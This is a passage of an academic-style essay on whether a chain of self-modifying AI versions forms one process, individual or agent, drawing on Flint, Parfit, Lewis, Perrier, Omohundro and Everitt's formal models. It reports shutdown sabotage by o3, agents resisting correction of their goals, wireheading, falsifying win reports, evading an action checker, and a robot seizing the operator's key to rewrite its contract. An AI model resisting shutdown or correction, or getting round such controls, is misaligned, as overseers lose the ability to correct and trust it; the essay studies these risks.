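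x_new = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

The expression 4x(x² − 2) is the slope of the function at x, and the program takes a small step downhill. Starting from 1, the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates climb towards 1.41421. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next value is 2.916 and the estimates fall to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after a change like this.

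The basin contains only some of the numbers that the computer can represent, although Flint describes it as all of them. From −1, the program settles on the negative root, −1.41421. From 0, where the slope is zero, it stops immediately, and from 100 the estimates jump further and further away. This fits his more general remark that every basin has an edge. He says that a system dies when a disturbance pushes it over the edge.

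He also imagines builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls during the night, the builders replace them the next day. A billiard table is not an optimizing system, because moving one ball while the others are rolling will probably change where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because if it is knocked into a new orbit, it stays there.

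Flint treats the optimiser and the thing it optimises as one system because an unfinished house has no tendency to correct itself without its builders, and a stored number has none without the computer. Some systems have no separate optimiser. A tree, for example, grows towards its full size and can regrow from a stump, but no particular part of it does the optimising. Flint uses "duality" to mean how clearly the optimiser can be separated from what it optimises. Self-modifying AI has low duality because the code of version 0 is both what makes the changes and what is changed.

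On this account, replacing version 0 with version 1 is a change inside the system, like one builder taking over from another at the end of a shift. The process continues as long as the new state is in the basin and the target stays the same. In Flint's terms, the DGM's archive probably enlarged the basin, because a run could recover from a broken agent by returning to a working one.

A small change to the code can violate the requirement that the target stay the same. Flint describes a robot that moves a ball to the bottom of a valley. Changing one sign in its code could make it take the ball to the top instead, with the same skill and persistence. If a rewrite did this to version 2b, the machines would keep running and marks would still pass from version to version. The chain would remain connected by Salmon's and Lewin's criteria, but it would no longer be the same optimizing system.

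A reviewer commenting beneath Flint's essay points out that his definition is close to the standard mathematical idea of an attractor. The reviewer argues that an agent must also be able to learn, so that it can steer towards its goal in many worlds without knowing which one it is in. An epidemic can count as an optimizing system without being an agent. This distinction matters when using Flint's definition to identify dangerous AI, but a criterion for being one process should cover epidemics and trees.

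Choosing the target is a bigger difficulty. A metal bar heated at one end tends towards an even temperature, so it passes the test if that is the chosen target. An AI system meant to improve indefinitely has no final configuration. Flint notices the same thing about a person trying to make money, since there is no highest bank balance and more is always better. To test his criterion, someone would have to choose in advance a target, such as solving half of the tasks in a benchmark, and a date for reaching it.

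### The boundary in two real chains

The first case is a coding agent that runs on one computer together with its language model, its tests and its stored versions. If someone deletes one of its tools, the agent may write the tool again, or the system may restart from a stored version. If someone deletes the tests, the system loses its tendency to improve. The tests therefore belong inside the boundary, even though the agent never edits them. The language model belongs there too, since it responds to every version of the code and produces every edit. The system also needs electricity, but Flint allows us to treat a power source as given from outside. A reasonable rule is to include whatever responds to the state of the chain and changes what happens next. This rule includes the tests, because they respond to each new version, but not the power station, which supplies electricity whichever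 version is running.

The actual DGM extended well beyond one computer. Its agents relied on commercial models, which run in data centres that the researchers don't control. If a provider had withdrawn its model halfway through, the run would have stopped unless the researchers found a replacement. The process therefore included those data centres and, at least when something went wrong, the researchers.

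The boundary must be wider still when a laboratory trains each model from random weights. A mark in the old model's weights has no direct route into the new ones. An odd phrase the old model often used might reach the new model through training examples the old model wrote, but only if staff or their software included them in the data. The old model also does nothing by itself to recover from a failed training run. The staff find the fault and restart the run or replace faulty data. The tendency to produce a better model belongs to the laboratory as a whole, just as the tendency to produce a house belongs to the chamber with the builders in it. A series of models trained from scratch is therefore one process in Flint's sense only if the boundary includes the laboratory. When a company continues training an existing model, a mark can pass directly through the weights, so the mark test can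 succeed within a smaller boundary, but recovery still depends mostly on the staff.

It is less clear why the boundary should stop at the laboratory. Its staff respond to customers, investors and rival companies, and its chips come from other firms. Flint suggests judging a system over a fixed period, which helps because the right boundary depends on the length of the period. The laboratory and its data centre may be enough to explain how a three-month training run recovers from setbacks. Over ten years, an isolated laboratory would wear out its chips and lose its staff, so the boundary would have to include suppliers and new recruits. The whole industry may be a better unit over that period, because rival laboratories also read one another's papers and hire one another's researchers. If AI systems could one day run the research and recover from failures without help, the boundary would no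 longer need to include the staff.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that recursive improvement can involve a combination of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, rather than one AI rewriting itself. Its example is AlphaEvolve, which combined a language model's suggestions with search and automatic testing to improve algorithms and computing procedures, some of them relevant to AI development. The people who built AlphaEvolve supplied the objectives and the means of evaluation. Calling such a system one process therefore requires some reason other than that a single program edits itself.

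A distributed arrangement may still be one process. Flint treats a team of builders, their materials and the site as one system because together they tend towards a finished house despite disturbances. Sienicki and Sienicki define recursive improvement by whether the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. They stress that better AI may not make research more productive, and that more productive research may not lead to better AI. For example, a model that writes code quickly will contribute little to its successor if the researchers are mostly waiting for chips. The laboratory may still be one optimizing system in that case, with its staff doing most of the work, but the AI will not be driving its own improvement.

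A useful test for branches is whether they still depend on each other. Suppose someone cuts the connection between the two machines after 2a and 2b have diverged. If both carry on exactly as before, they are two processes with a shared past. If 2a slows down because it was using 2b's results, the two were still parts of one process before the cut.

Versions that are parts of one process in this sense need not share a goal. In a chess game, every move responds to the previous one, but the players want opposite results. Versions 2a and 2b could affect each other constantly because they were competing for the same computers, and cutting the connection would then change the behaviour of both.

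The outcome of a single physical process can be easy or hard to predict. The satellite and the billiard balls both follow connected physical processes, but engineers can predict a satellite's path far ahead, while the balls become hard to predict after a few collisions. Flint's criterion requires an optimizing system to move predictably towards a target set, and a smaller set allows a more specific prediction. For the square-root program, the set is a single number. For a tree, it includes every possible arrangement of branches at full size, so a forester can predict roughly how tall the tree will grow without knowing where its branches will be.

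## Whether the versions are one individual

A connected process can contain many individuals, as a human family does. Whether a chain of versions is one individual or several depends on numerical identity, the strict sameness that makes a child and the adult they become one person.

Change over time does not rule out numerical identity. One person can be 110 centimetres tall as a child in 1990 and 175 as an adult in 2020 without contradiction, because the two heights belong to different times. In the same way, one AI system could have its old planning code on Monday and its new planning code on Tuesday. "Version 1" and "version 2a" would then name the same system at two stages of its history.

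### Fission

Dates do not help when the chain of versions branches. If version 1 were the same individual as both 2a and 2b, then 2a and 2b would be the same individual, and that individual could be on and off at the same time. Philosophers call this fission, and every account of identity over time has to give up some assumption to deal with it.

If we go by the hardware, the original is whichever system stays on the first machine, and the other began to exist when someone copied it onto the second. This resembles the view that a human person is a particular living organism. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) applies this view to AI by treating a model's weights as a physical object, so the model persists for as long as that object does. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, includes a "Fission Non-Identity Theorem", which states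 that two copies on separate physical lineages are numerically distinct after the split, even if their information matches exactly at first. The proof is short because the paper's definitions already tie each individual to a physical lineage. The theorem does not settle which copy, if either, is the original.

Hardware does little to settle whether the versions are one individual. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that a single conversation with a language model may run on chips in several data centres. An operator could also copy version 1 onto two new machines and wipe the first, and then neither copy would have a better claim than the other to be version 1.

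Another view is that a later system is the same individual as an earlier one if it inherits enough of the earlier one's memory and character and no other system inherits as much. Version 1 would survive as 2a if nobody had made 2b. But if someone has made 2b, perhaps in another building, version 1 no longer exists, even though 2a is the same either way. This makes a system's survival depend on a machine with which it has no contact, which is hard to believe.

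### Parfit, Lewis and Sider

The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted this strange result in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. He argued that a single branch would preserve everything a person could want from survival, and that adding a second branch takes nothing away from the first. Someone facing fission therefore has no reason to fear it as they would fear death, even if neither resulting person is strictly the same person as the original. Parfit thought that psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so an old woman may be continuous with a girl whose life she hardly remembers.

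Parfit wrote about what people have reason to care about, and it is unclear whether a program has such reasons. His approach is still useful for AI because it replaces a yes-or-no question with questions of degree. An engineer may want to know how many of version 1's skills 2a has kept, and a customer whether it has kept their orders. Both questions have answers even if nobody can say whether 2a is version 1. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* applies Parfit's conclusion in an experiment on models, testing whether a model that identifies with something copyable treats the continuation of that thing elsewhere as sufficient.

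David Lewis, in *Survival and Identity* (1976), tried to preserve the view that identity is what matters in survival. He treated a person as a whole made up of stages spread over time, much as a road is made up of stretches. Two roads can share a stretch before they diverge. Likewise, one individual consists of versions 0, 1 and 2a, and another consists of versions 0, 1 and 2b. They share their early stages but are never identical, so the contradiction disappears. This implies that there were two individuals before anyone made a copy. Lewis replied that we often count more loosely. For example, we would ordinarily say that a pedestrian who crosses the shared stretch has crossed one road.

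Theodore Sider, in *Four-Dimensionalism* (2001), argues that our names usually refer to the brief stages. Version 1 is one stage, and saying that it will rewrite its planning code means that it has a later counterpart that does so. Version 1 can have both 2a and 2b as counterparts without contradiction, because a counterpart doesn't have to be identical to it. Counting over time is harder, since a strict count of stages would give an enormous number of AI systems that ran on a machine last week. Sider allows that in such sentences we count whole histories instead.

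| Account | Before the copy | After the split | What happened to version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One individual | Two individuals | It continues on the first machine |
| Parfit | One individual | Two new individuals | It no longer exists, but nothing that matters is missing |
| Lewis | Two individuals that share every stage so far | Two individuals | It was a stage of both |
| Sider | One stage | Two stages | It has two later counterparts |

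The accounts differ on whether version 1's plans are carried out. Suppose version 1 records "I will finish this task". After the split, 2a finishes the task, but an engineer deletes 2b. For Sider, the statement was true because a counterpart of version 1 finished the task, but "I will be deleted" would also have been true. For Lewis, two individuals shared the stage that recorded the intention, and one of them never carried it out. He later suggested that a thought at a shared stage can only be about "us".

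Someone who knows what each system inherited will make the same forecast of what 2a and 2b will do, whichever account is right. Knowing only that 2a "is" version 1 does not help much in predicting its behaviour.

### Gradual replacement and sudden retraining

Identity is also uncertain in a chain that never branches. Suppose each modification preserves a random 80% of the memories, habits and skills that remain from version 0. Version 1 has 80% of what version 0 had, version 2 has 64%, version 3 has 51% and version 4 has 41%. If strong connectedness requires keeping at least half, versions up to three steps apart are strongly connected. Version 10 is then continuous with version 0 through overlapping links, although it keeps only about 11% of the original memories, habits and skills.

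Lewis discussed the human equivalent, the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years and whose later life might have little connection to his early life. Lewis took an individual to be the largest possible set of stages that are all strongly connected to one another. By this definition, the eleven versions from 0 to 10 contain eight overlapping individuals, the first made up of versions 0 to 3 and the last of versions 7 to 10. If the threshold is 40%, there are seven individuals of five versions each, and nothing in the machines determines which threshold is correct.

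In the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, sailors replace a ship's planks one at a time until none of the original wood remains. Arbel and colleagues describe an AI agent that similarly receives new weights, a new system prompt (its standing instructions) and new conversations over time. They observe that psychological continuity does not settle how much an agent can change and still be the same agent.

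Whether a program remains the same individual may also depend on how quickly it changes. One team might rewrite 1% of a program's code every day until none of the old code is left, while another installs the same final code overnight. If only the gradual route preserves identity, then two identical programs differ in whether they are still the original. Defenders of continuity accept this because they hold that identity depends on history. Parfit considered a range of cases from no replacement to complete replacement and concluded that no point in between marks where one person ends and another begins.

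Thomas Hobbes extended the puzzle in the seventeenth century by imagining that someone keeps the old planks and builds a second ship from them. The same thing routinely happens with software, because engineers keep old versions and can run them again. In the DGM, each agent edits a copy of its code, and the original stays in the archive. Every modification therefore adds a branch instead of replacing an agent, and strictly speaking no agent in the archive has changed itself.

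Training a new model from random weights is the most abrupt case, but the new model may still write and reason much like the old one if it learned from the old one's text. Whether that similarity counts as psychological continuity depends on what causes it. *Against Coercion* (2026) follows the common view that continuity needs a suitable causal mechanism. For people, the normal mechanism is the survival of the brain, and a stranger who memorized someone's diary would not become that person. Language models have no such normal mechanism, and training on text from earlier models is one of the usual ways to make a new one, so it is hard to call it the wrong kind of cause.

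### What plays the part of memory and character

Psychological accounts of identity were developed for people, whose memories and character are held in one brain, but an AI system may store them in different files. John Locke's theory that personal identity consists in continuity of memory favours 2a as the continuation of version 1, because 2a kept version 1's memory. A theory based on character favours 2b, which kept version 1's planning code.

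*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) argues against relying on memory alone. It cites Oliver Sacks's case studies of people with severe amnesia, who kept aspects of themselves through practised skills, emotional continuity and the people around them. *Against Coercion* requires a stable core of characteristics that change slowly if at all, while more superficial ones can change freely. Both proposals seem right for people, but applying them to 2a requires deciding whether a way of planning is a core or superficial characteristic.

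An AI's identity could lie in at least four things: the weights, the surrounding code, the stored memory or the persona, meaning the character it presents in conversation. The weights hold most of a language model's knowledge and dispositions, so they are the closest to a person's character. They stayed frozen in the DGM, so if the weights are the individual, 80 rounds of self-modification only gave it new tools. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* describes an "Agent" self-conception that includes the tools a system acts through as well as its weights. It draws on the thesis that a person's notebook or calculator can be part of their mind. By that standard, every round of the DGM changed the agent itself.

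A persona can move between machines because it depends partly on text. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued that this is not real continuity. He compares it to one doctor taking over another's clinical notes, where the patient's record continues but the two doctors are not psychologically continuous. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) replies that two running instances of the same model, unlike two doctors, are functional duplicates, so a second instance with the same transcript could continue the character that the first one simulated. The paper concedes that this reply fails when a service sends some questions to a larger model and others to a smaller one. Self-modification creates the same difficulty. If version 2a takes over version 1's transcript after a large change to the weights, the two are no longer duplicates, and Birch's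 comparison seems more convincing.

The parts of an identity also have to work together. A language model keeps no record of earlier calls, so the surrounding program has to supply its name, role and rules each time, from prompts, stored memory or retrieved documents. In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) define two scores for how well these parts persist. The weak persistence score is the share of stretches of activity in which every part is active at some step. The strong score, which can never exceed the weak one, is the share in which all the parts are active at the same step.

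One constructed example is an agent in which one ingredient is active only at even-numbered steps and another only at odd-numbered steps. Its weak score is 1 because each ingredient is active at some point, and its strong score is 0 because the two are never active together. If the ingredients were a role as a data analyst and a rule about privacy, the agent could describe each correctly when asked and still analyse data without applying the rule. The example proves that the two scores can differ in this way, but not that they often do. Both scores also depend on a list of ingredients, and whoever writes the list decides what the identity consists of.

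### Counting AIs for the law

Arbel and colleagues ask what a court would need to know, leaving aside what makes a person. They imagine a home in 2030 where a Claude agent offers to improve a slow internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7, sends out small open-source Qwen agents and works with the household's Alexa. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude build listed in the logs. Before anyone can assign responsibility, they must work out how many AI actors there were and which of them acted.

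The article divides identity into two problems. Thin identity connects each action to a responsible human or company, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a fine or a loss of permission reaches the system whose decisions it is meant to influence. The article argues that thin identity is not enough because people cannot watch every decision an agent makes, and that a competent agent, conscious or not, will respond to penalties that get in the way of its goals.

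Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins. Whether the law should treat them as one individual or two depends on what they care about. If Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two. If instead each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's offences to keep Betty free. Only a penalty on both will deter them, so the law should treat them as one.

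Under this rule, 2a and 2b are one unit if they pursue shared goals and two units if they compete. But the rule counts agents, not individuals in the strict sense. Anna and Betty are still two women even when the law treats them as one, so the article does not conflict with Lewis or Sider.

Even exact copies may count as separate agents. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend does it, because the goal is to climb it themselves. Similarly, version 1 and its copy can cooperate if version 1's goal is for users to get help, but they are rivals if its goal is to be the one who helps. Whether ending one conversation shuts an AI down also depends on whether the agent is that conversation, the persona or the whole model.

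Shutdown experiments offer some evidence about how current models treat their copies. In July 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt added that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again, resistance increased among the models that already showed it. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the addition also made the shutdown sound more dramatic, and a model trained on human stories might react to that without any settled view of what it is. The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's November 2025 commitment to preserve the weights of its retired models. The company hopes that this will reduce resistance to shutdown, but it can work only if the models treat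 preserved weights as survival.

Because goals are hard to observe, the article proposes a legal entity that would make counting them unnecessary. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would have human owners and AI managers. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued, and every official action would need its digital certificate. An AI manager would have good reason to share control only with systems that share its goals, since others could spend the A-corp's money on different ones. For example, a Claude agent trying to book a flight to Istanbul might let an agent with the goal of booking one to Copenhagen research taxis, but would not let it control the money. A-corps that shared control with the wrong systems would run out of money and computing power, and the survivors would tend to behave like single agents.

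This is a prediction about institutions that do not exist yet. It assumes that AI managers can recognise shared goals or that enough badly run A-corps will fail, and each failure may leave unpaid victims. The proposal solves one problem that counting by goals creates. If 2a has different goals from version 1, it would count as a new agent under a rule based only on goals, and nobody would be left to pay for damage that version 1 caused. An A-corp would still owe the money after all its original AI systems had gone.

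### Perrier's algebraic test

Lawmakers can choose a boundary that suits their purpose. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) asks whether a system could have a boundary of its own if it can rewrite everything, including whatever lets anyone recognise it as the same system. He argues that any modification must leave some structure unchanged, because otherwise there would be nothing that had been modified. He calls this structure a supplement, a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida.

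Perrier represents the state of a system as a vector, which in simple cases is a list of numbers. Operators act on these vectors, much as a matrix does. The update operator U changes the state. The difference operator D distinguishes the parts of the state by giving each a different label. The self-representation operator R builds the system's description of itself from those distinctions. For any two operators, the commutator

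[X, Y] = XY − YX

is zero if the order in which they act makes no difference. If [U, D] is zero, the update may change the state but preserves the distinctions that D makes.

A criterion of identity is a projector Π, an operator that has the same effect whether applied once or twice (Π² = Π). It separates each state into an identity-bearing part and a remainder. Perrier doesn't specify what the identity-bearing part is, so it could be a pattern of behaviour, a causal history or a piece of hardware. The projector must be non-trivial, meaning it can't be 0, which keeps nothing, or 1, which keeps everything. A system has unconditional identity if some non-trivial projector commutes with U, D and R. Otherwise its identity is "supplemental", meaning it holds only relative to someone's choice of what to treat as fixed.

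His propagation theorem concerns a self-representation R that combines D with operators that commute with U, using only finite sums, products and multiplication by constants. In that case,

[U, R] = Σⱼ Aⱼ [U, D] Bⱼ

for some operators Aⱼ and Bⱼ that depend on how R is built. The proof uses a product rule like the one in calculus, [U, YZ] = [U, Y]Z + Y[U, Z], which brings out a factor of [U, D] wherever D appears in R. If U and D do not commute, then U and R do not commute either, unless the terms of the sum vanish or cancel. A corollary adds that any projector that commutes with both U and D must also commute with [U, D], which leaves fewer candidates.

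The theorem depends on the linear model and on the assumption that R is built this way. Perrier excludes systems whose self-descriptions rely on references fixed from outside the system. He also says existing systems, including the DGM, come close to the fully self-modifying class without reaching it. He describes the DGM as altering the framework that evaluates its agents, but its agents could not edit the tests or the archive rules, so it is further from that class than he suggests.

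Perrier then argues that a superintelligence would belong to the class, because maximal adaptivity means that it could modify every part of itself, so no part would stay fixed under every possible update. But being able to change something doesn't mean changing it, just as a person who can legally change her name at any time may keep it for life. A superintelligence could be able to rewrite its core and still make a thousand updates that leave it unchanged.

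### A two-by-two case

The following example is an addition here and does not come from Perrier's paper. Let the state be a pair of numbers (x, y), and let

U = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and D = [[1, 0], [0, 2]],

where the inner brackets are the rows of each matrix. U turns (x, y) into (x + y, y). D multiplies the first number by its label, 1, and the second by its label, 2. The commutator is

UD − DU = [[1, 2], [0, 2]] − [[1, 1], [0, 2]] = [[0, 1], [0, 0]].

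This matrix, N, is not zero, so the order of updating and describing matters. For example, if the self-representation R is D and the system starts from (3, 2), updating first gives (5, 2), which the system then describes as (5, 4). Describing first gives (3, 4), which the update turns into (7, 4).

If R is D², its commutator with U is 3N, so R does not commute with U either. The theorem's exception occurs when R is D² − 3D, which makes the commutator 3N − 3N = 0. This R commutes with U only because it multiplies both numbers by −2 and so no longer distinguishes the two parts.

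U is the identity matrix plus N, so any matrix that commutes with U also commutes with N and must have the form [[a, b], [0, a]]. Its square is [[a², 2ab], [0, a²]]. A projector equals its own square, so a must be 0 or 1, and in both cases b must be 0. The only projectors that commute with U are therefore the zero matrix and the identity matrix. The system has no unconditional identity, and with R = D it meets every condition for Perrier's fully self-modifying class.

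But U is an ordinary shear, the operation that slants a square into a parallelogram. It also describes a savings account with balance x and monthly deposit y. Each month the balance becomes x + y and the deposit stays the same. Nobody would say the account loses its identity every month, and anyone can recover the previous balance by subtracting y.

The account fails Perrier's test because the test requires independence in both directions. The identity-bearing part, y, never changes, but it affects the remainder, x. The projector that keeps y and discards x seems a reasonable choice because y is constant, but it doesn't commute, since commuting would require that neither part affect the other. This requirement is too strict for most things we regard as persisting. A country's constitution may stay the same for a century while it shapes the laws made under it, and that influence is a large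 part of its importance.

A weaker test would require only that the remainder cannot affect the core. This condition, ΠU = ΠUΠ, means that the core's next state depends only on its current state. The savings account passes this test with y as its core.

The original test is also sensitive to tiny numerical differences. If the bottom-right entry of U is 1.001 instead of 1, the update is almost the same, but two non-trivial projectors now commute with U. They still do not commute with D, so the account would lack unconditional identity, but partly because of how somebody chose to label its parts.

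Perrier also describes a non-zero [U, D] as U acting on D, but in the savings account, D is the same matrix before and after every update. The theorem is correct as algebra, but U and D failing to commute does not by itself show that a system has altered the means of recognising it. His conclusion that identity may hold relative to a chosen frame is easier to accept. A bank similarly identifies an account by its number and ignores the balance.

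### Identity secured from outside

Perrier observes that ordinary software gets its identity from outside, through version-control records, deployment systems, cryptographic checks and institutions. A version-control system would record 2a and 2b as two branches from version 1, so engineers could trace either one back to version 1 without deciding which, if either, is the original.

The law can also supply a criterion. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) finds one in the European Union's AI Act, which identifies a high-risk system partly by its intended purpose. Under the Act, a "substantial modification" is enough to end the system's identity. The paper compares this with a philosophical account on which an artefact's identity over time depends on its function and on whether it can still be trusted to perform it. It warns that the comparison needs care for systems built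 on large language models, whose function may not correspond neatly to one intended purpose.

In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a protected layer for robots that keep learning after deployment. They separate who the robot is from what it can currently do. A written contract states what the robot is for, what it must not do, which skills it has, which bodies it may use and who may update it. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the contract, serves as the robot's public identity. The contract does not include the weights, so learning does not change the hash. A separate program checks the effects of each proposed action and blocks actions that the contract does not allow. The robot cannot widen its own authority, because that requires a contract change signed with the operator's key.

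Qin and colleagues compare this with the Ship of Theseus, with the contract preserving identity while the planks change. The contract influences everything the robot does, but nothing the robot learns can alter the contract, which is the same one-way relation as between y and x in the savings account. A protected layer like this would therefore pass the weaker test but fail a strict requirement of independence in both directions.

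They also tested whether behaviour alone could identify a system. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, models from different companies, gave identical answers to all 24 questions about how they would handle governance decisions. An operator who relied on those questions would not notice if someone replaced one model with the other. A longer test might tell the two apart, but a replacement could still differ only in ways the test did not cover.

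The layer is only as good as the program that checks effects. In a software test with 32 attempts to get around the rules, a checker that looked only at the names of actions wrongly allowed 75% of the attempts, while one that traced what each action affected allowed none. The tracing worked in a restricted setting, and nobody knows how to do it reliably for every action an open-ended system might take. Qin and colleagues, who built the runtime they use as their main example, know of no demonstration in which one robot ran under such a scheme for its whole working life.

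Fission remains possible. If the contract permits two bodies and someone copies the robot into both, the copies have the same contract and therefore the same hash. Any number of machines can be bound by the same commitments, so sharing a hash isn't sufficient for identity. It isn't necessary either, since a signed change produces a new hash and Qin and colleagues still regard the robot as the same individual. The signed record connects the robot before and after the change, but an operator could sign different changes for each copy.

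The scheme secures identity by preventing the system from modifying one part of itself. A version that obtained the operator's key could rewrite the contract and sign the change, and the public record would show an authorised successor.

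## Whether later versions keep the goals of earlier ones

Successive versions of an AI act as one agent only if they share goals. Version 0 can leave a job for version 1 to finish only if version 1 will also pursue that job's goal. If version 1 has other goals, version 0's preparations are wasted or help a system with competing goals. A contract can specify what a robot is supposed to do, but the robot may still pursue something else.

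Some changes of goal are deliberate. Version 0 might give its successor a different problem to work on because this serves a larger plan. Goal drift is a change the earlier version did not choose, and it is a stronger reason to doubt that the whole chain is one agent.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the standard argument for expecting goals to last. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. His *AGI-08 Talk*, given in 2008 and published in 2009, illustrates the reasoning with a chess-playing robot. If the robot rewrites its learning algorithm to learn faster, it benefits for the rest of its existence. A rewrite that slightly changes its goals has an equally lasting effect, but the effect is bad by the robot's present standards, because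 the future robot will work towards something other than winning at chess. A robot that can foresee this has reason to avoid such rewrites. It also has reason to state its goals clearly, so that later versions can check further changes against them.

Omohundro described three exceptions. An agent might have an odd utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the agent for every moment in which its stored utility function has the value zero. An agent short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. The third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, comes from game theory. An agent might make itself value revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and show others that it has done so. This may deter them from attacking, which would serve the goals the agent had before the change.

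The argument assumes that the agent has consistent goals to begin with. Omohundro expected consistency because inconsistent agents waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without being better off. He expected a self-improving system to find such faults in itself and remove them. But removing the circle means giving up at least one of the three preferences, and the preferences themselves don't determine which one. A system that starts out inconsistent, as one trained on human text may well do, would have to change its goals before it had a consistent set to preserve.

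### Three ways to value a modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for the conditions under which it fails. In their model, an agent and its environment take turns. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action, such as a chess move, and the policy or utility function it will use from the next step on. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. An agent can leave itself unchanged by choosing its current policy again.

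What the agent does depends on how it calculates the value, Q, of each choice. In simplified form, the three value functions are:

Hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]

Ignorant: Q = E[uₜ + γV(π)]

Realistic: Q = E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)]

E is the expected value. The agent's present utility function is uₜ, and uₜ₊₁ is the one it will have after the modification. V is the value of everything that follows if the agent acts on the policy in brackets, where π is the policy it is evaluating now and πₜ₊₁ is the policy the modification would actually give it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. In the ignorant and realistic functions, V continues to use the present utility function, while in the hedonistic function it uses whichever one the agent has by then.

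Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that enters its moves through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the program wins half its games now but would win a tenth after the change because it would no longer have a reason to play well.

| Value function | Expected utility per game, unchanged | Expected utility per game, modified | Result |
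|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 | 1.0 | The program makes the change |
| Ignorant | 0.5 | 0.5 | The program is indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.5 | 0.1 | The program leaves its goal alone |

The hedonistic program evaluates a change by how satisfied its future self will be, and that satisfaction will be perfect. In the worst case, it becomes a system that works only to stay switched on. The ignorant program uses its present goal but doesn't account for the change's effect on its play, so it rates changing and not changing equally and may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic program both predicts how it would behave after the change and evaluates that behaviour by its present goal.

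The main theorem is that if a realistic agent begins with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions just as good as those the first policy would have chosen, judged by the first utility function. An agent that is acting optimally now will not choose a successor that acts worse on anything likely to happen, because that choice would have a lower expected value. The successor is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. The agent can still rewrite itself to run faster, and it may even adopt a policy that would behave terribly in situations that can never arise.

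Everitt and colleagues call this safe self-modification, but it is safe only if the first utility function was right. A realistic agent with a badly chosen goal will resist its designers' attempts to correct that goal. If the designers meant the agent to learn its goal gradually, it has a reason to stop learning early, because what it learned might change the goal. The theorem also covers only the utility function, not the information that reaches it. The chess program could still tamper with the chessboard software to make it report wins that never happened.

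The agent must also know which of its actions would modify it and what the effects would be, and it must always choose the action with the highest expected utility. No system that researchers have built works this way. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, used a fixed test to choose which versions to keep, and no agent calculated whether its successor would share its goals.

### What happens when the agent makes small mistakes

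Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model but dropped the assumption of perfect choice. Their ε-optimizer may pick an action whose expected value is up to ε (epsilon) below the best available. In this model the agent can earn at most 1 unit of utility per step, and so at most 1/(1 − γ) in total after discounting. After t steps of possible self-modification, the expected loss can be as large as

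min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The first term grows exponentially with t until it reaches the second, at which point the agent has lost everything there was to gain.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01. The agent can earn at most 10 units, so the permitted mistake is a thousandth of the total. Now suppose a possible successor will work perfectly for 66 steps and then become useless. The loss at that point will be 10 units, but the agent multiplies it by 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.00095, so it counts for less than 0.01 today and choosing this successor is permitted. With γ at 0.99, the same thing can happen after 917 steps, so a more patient agent is safe for longer, but not indefinitely.

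A rare trigger can have the same effect as a distant date. An agent might adopt a successor that behaves well except after one very unlikely observation. The expected loss is tiny, but if that observation occurs, the successor may lose all future utility.

Other imperfections do not grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that always choose what they judge best but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. An error of 0.01 in the utility function causes a loss of at most 2% of the maximum, however long the agent runs. With γ at 0.9, misjudging the probability of the next observation by up to one percentage point can cause a loss of about 16.5%, but this doesn't grow over time either. Such agents never adopt a successor that looks worse to them, so the original error stays the same size, whereas an ε-optimizer can adopt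 a successor that makes larger mistakes than it does.

These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this fast, and they assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time while nobody corrects it. If discounting reflects what people care about, there is little to worry about, because the discounted loss never exceeds ε. The problem arises when designers use discounting only to make planning manageable but want the system to work well for decades. Being aware of its own mistakes may not make the agent more careful in this model, because its reasoning about them is subject to the same errors.

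### Refusing to build a successor

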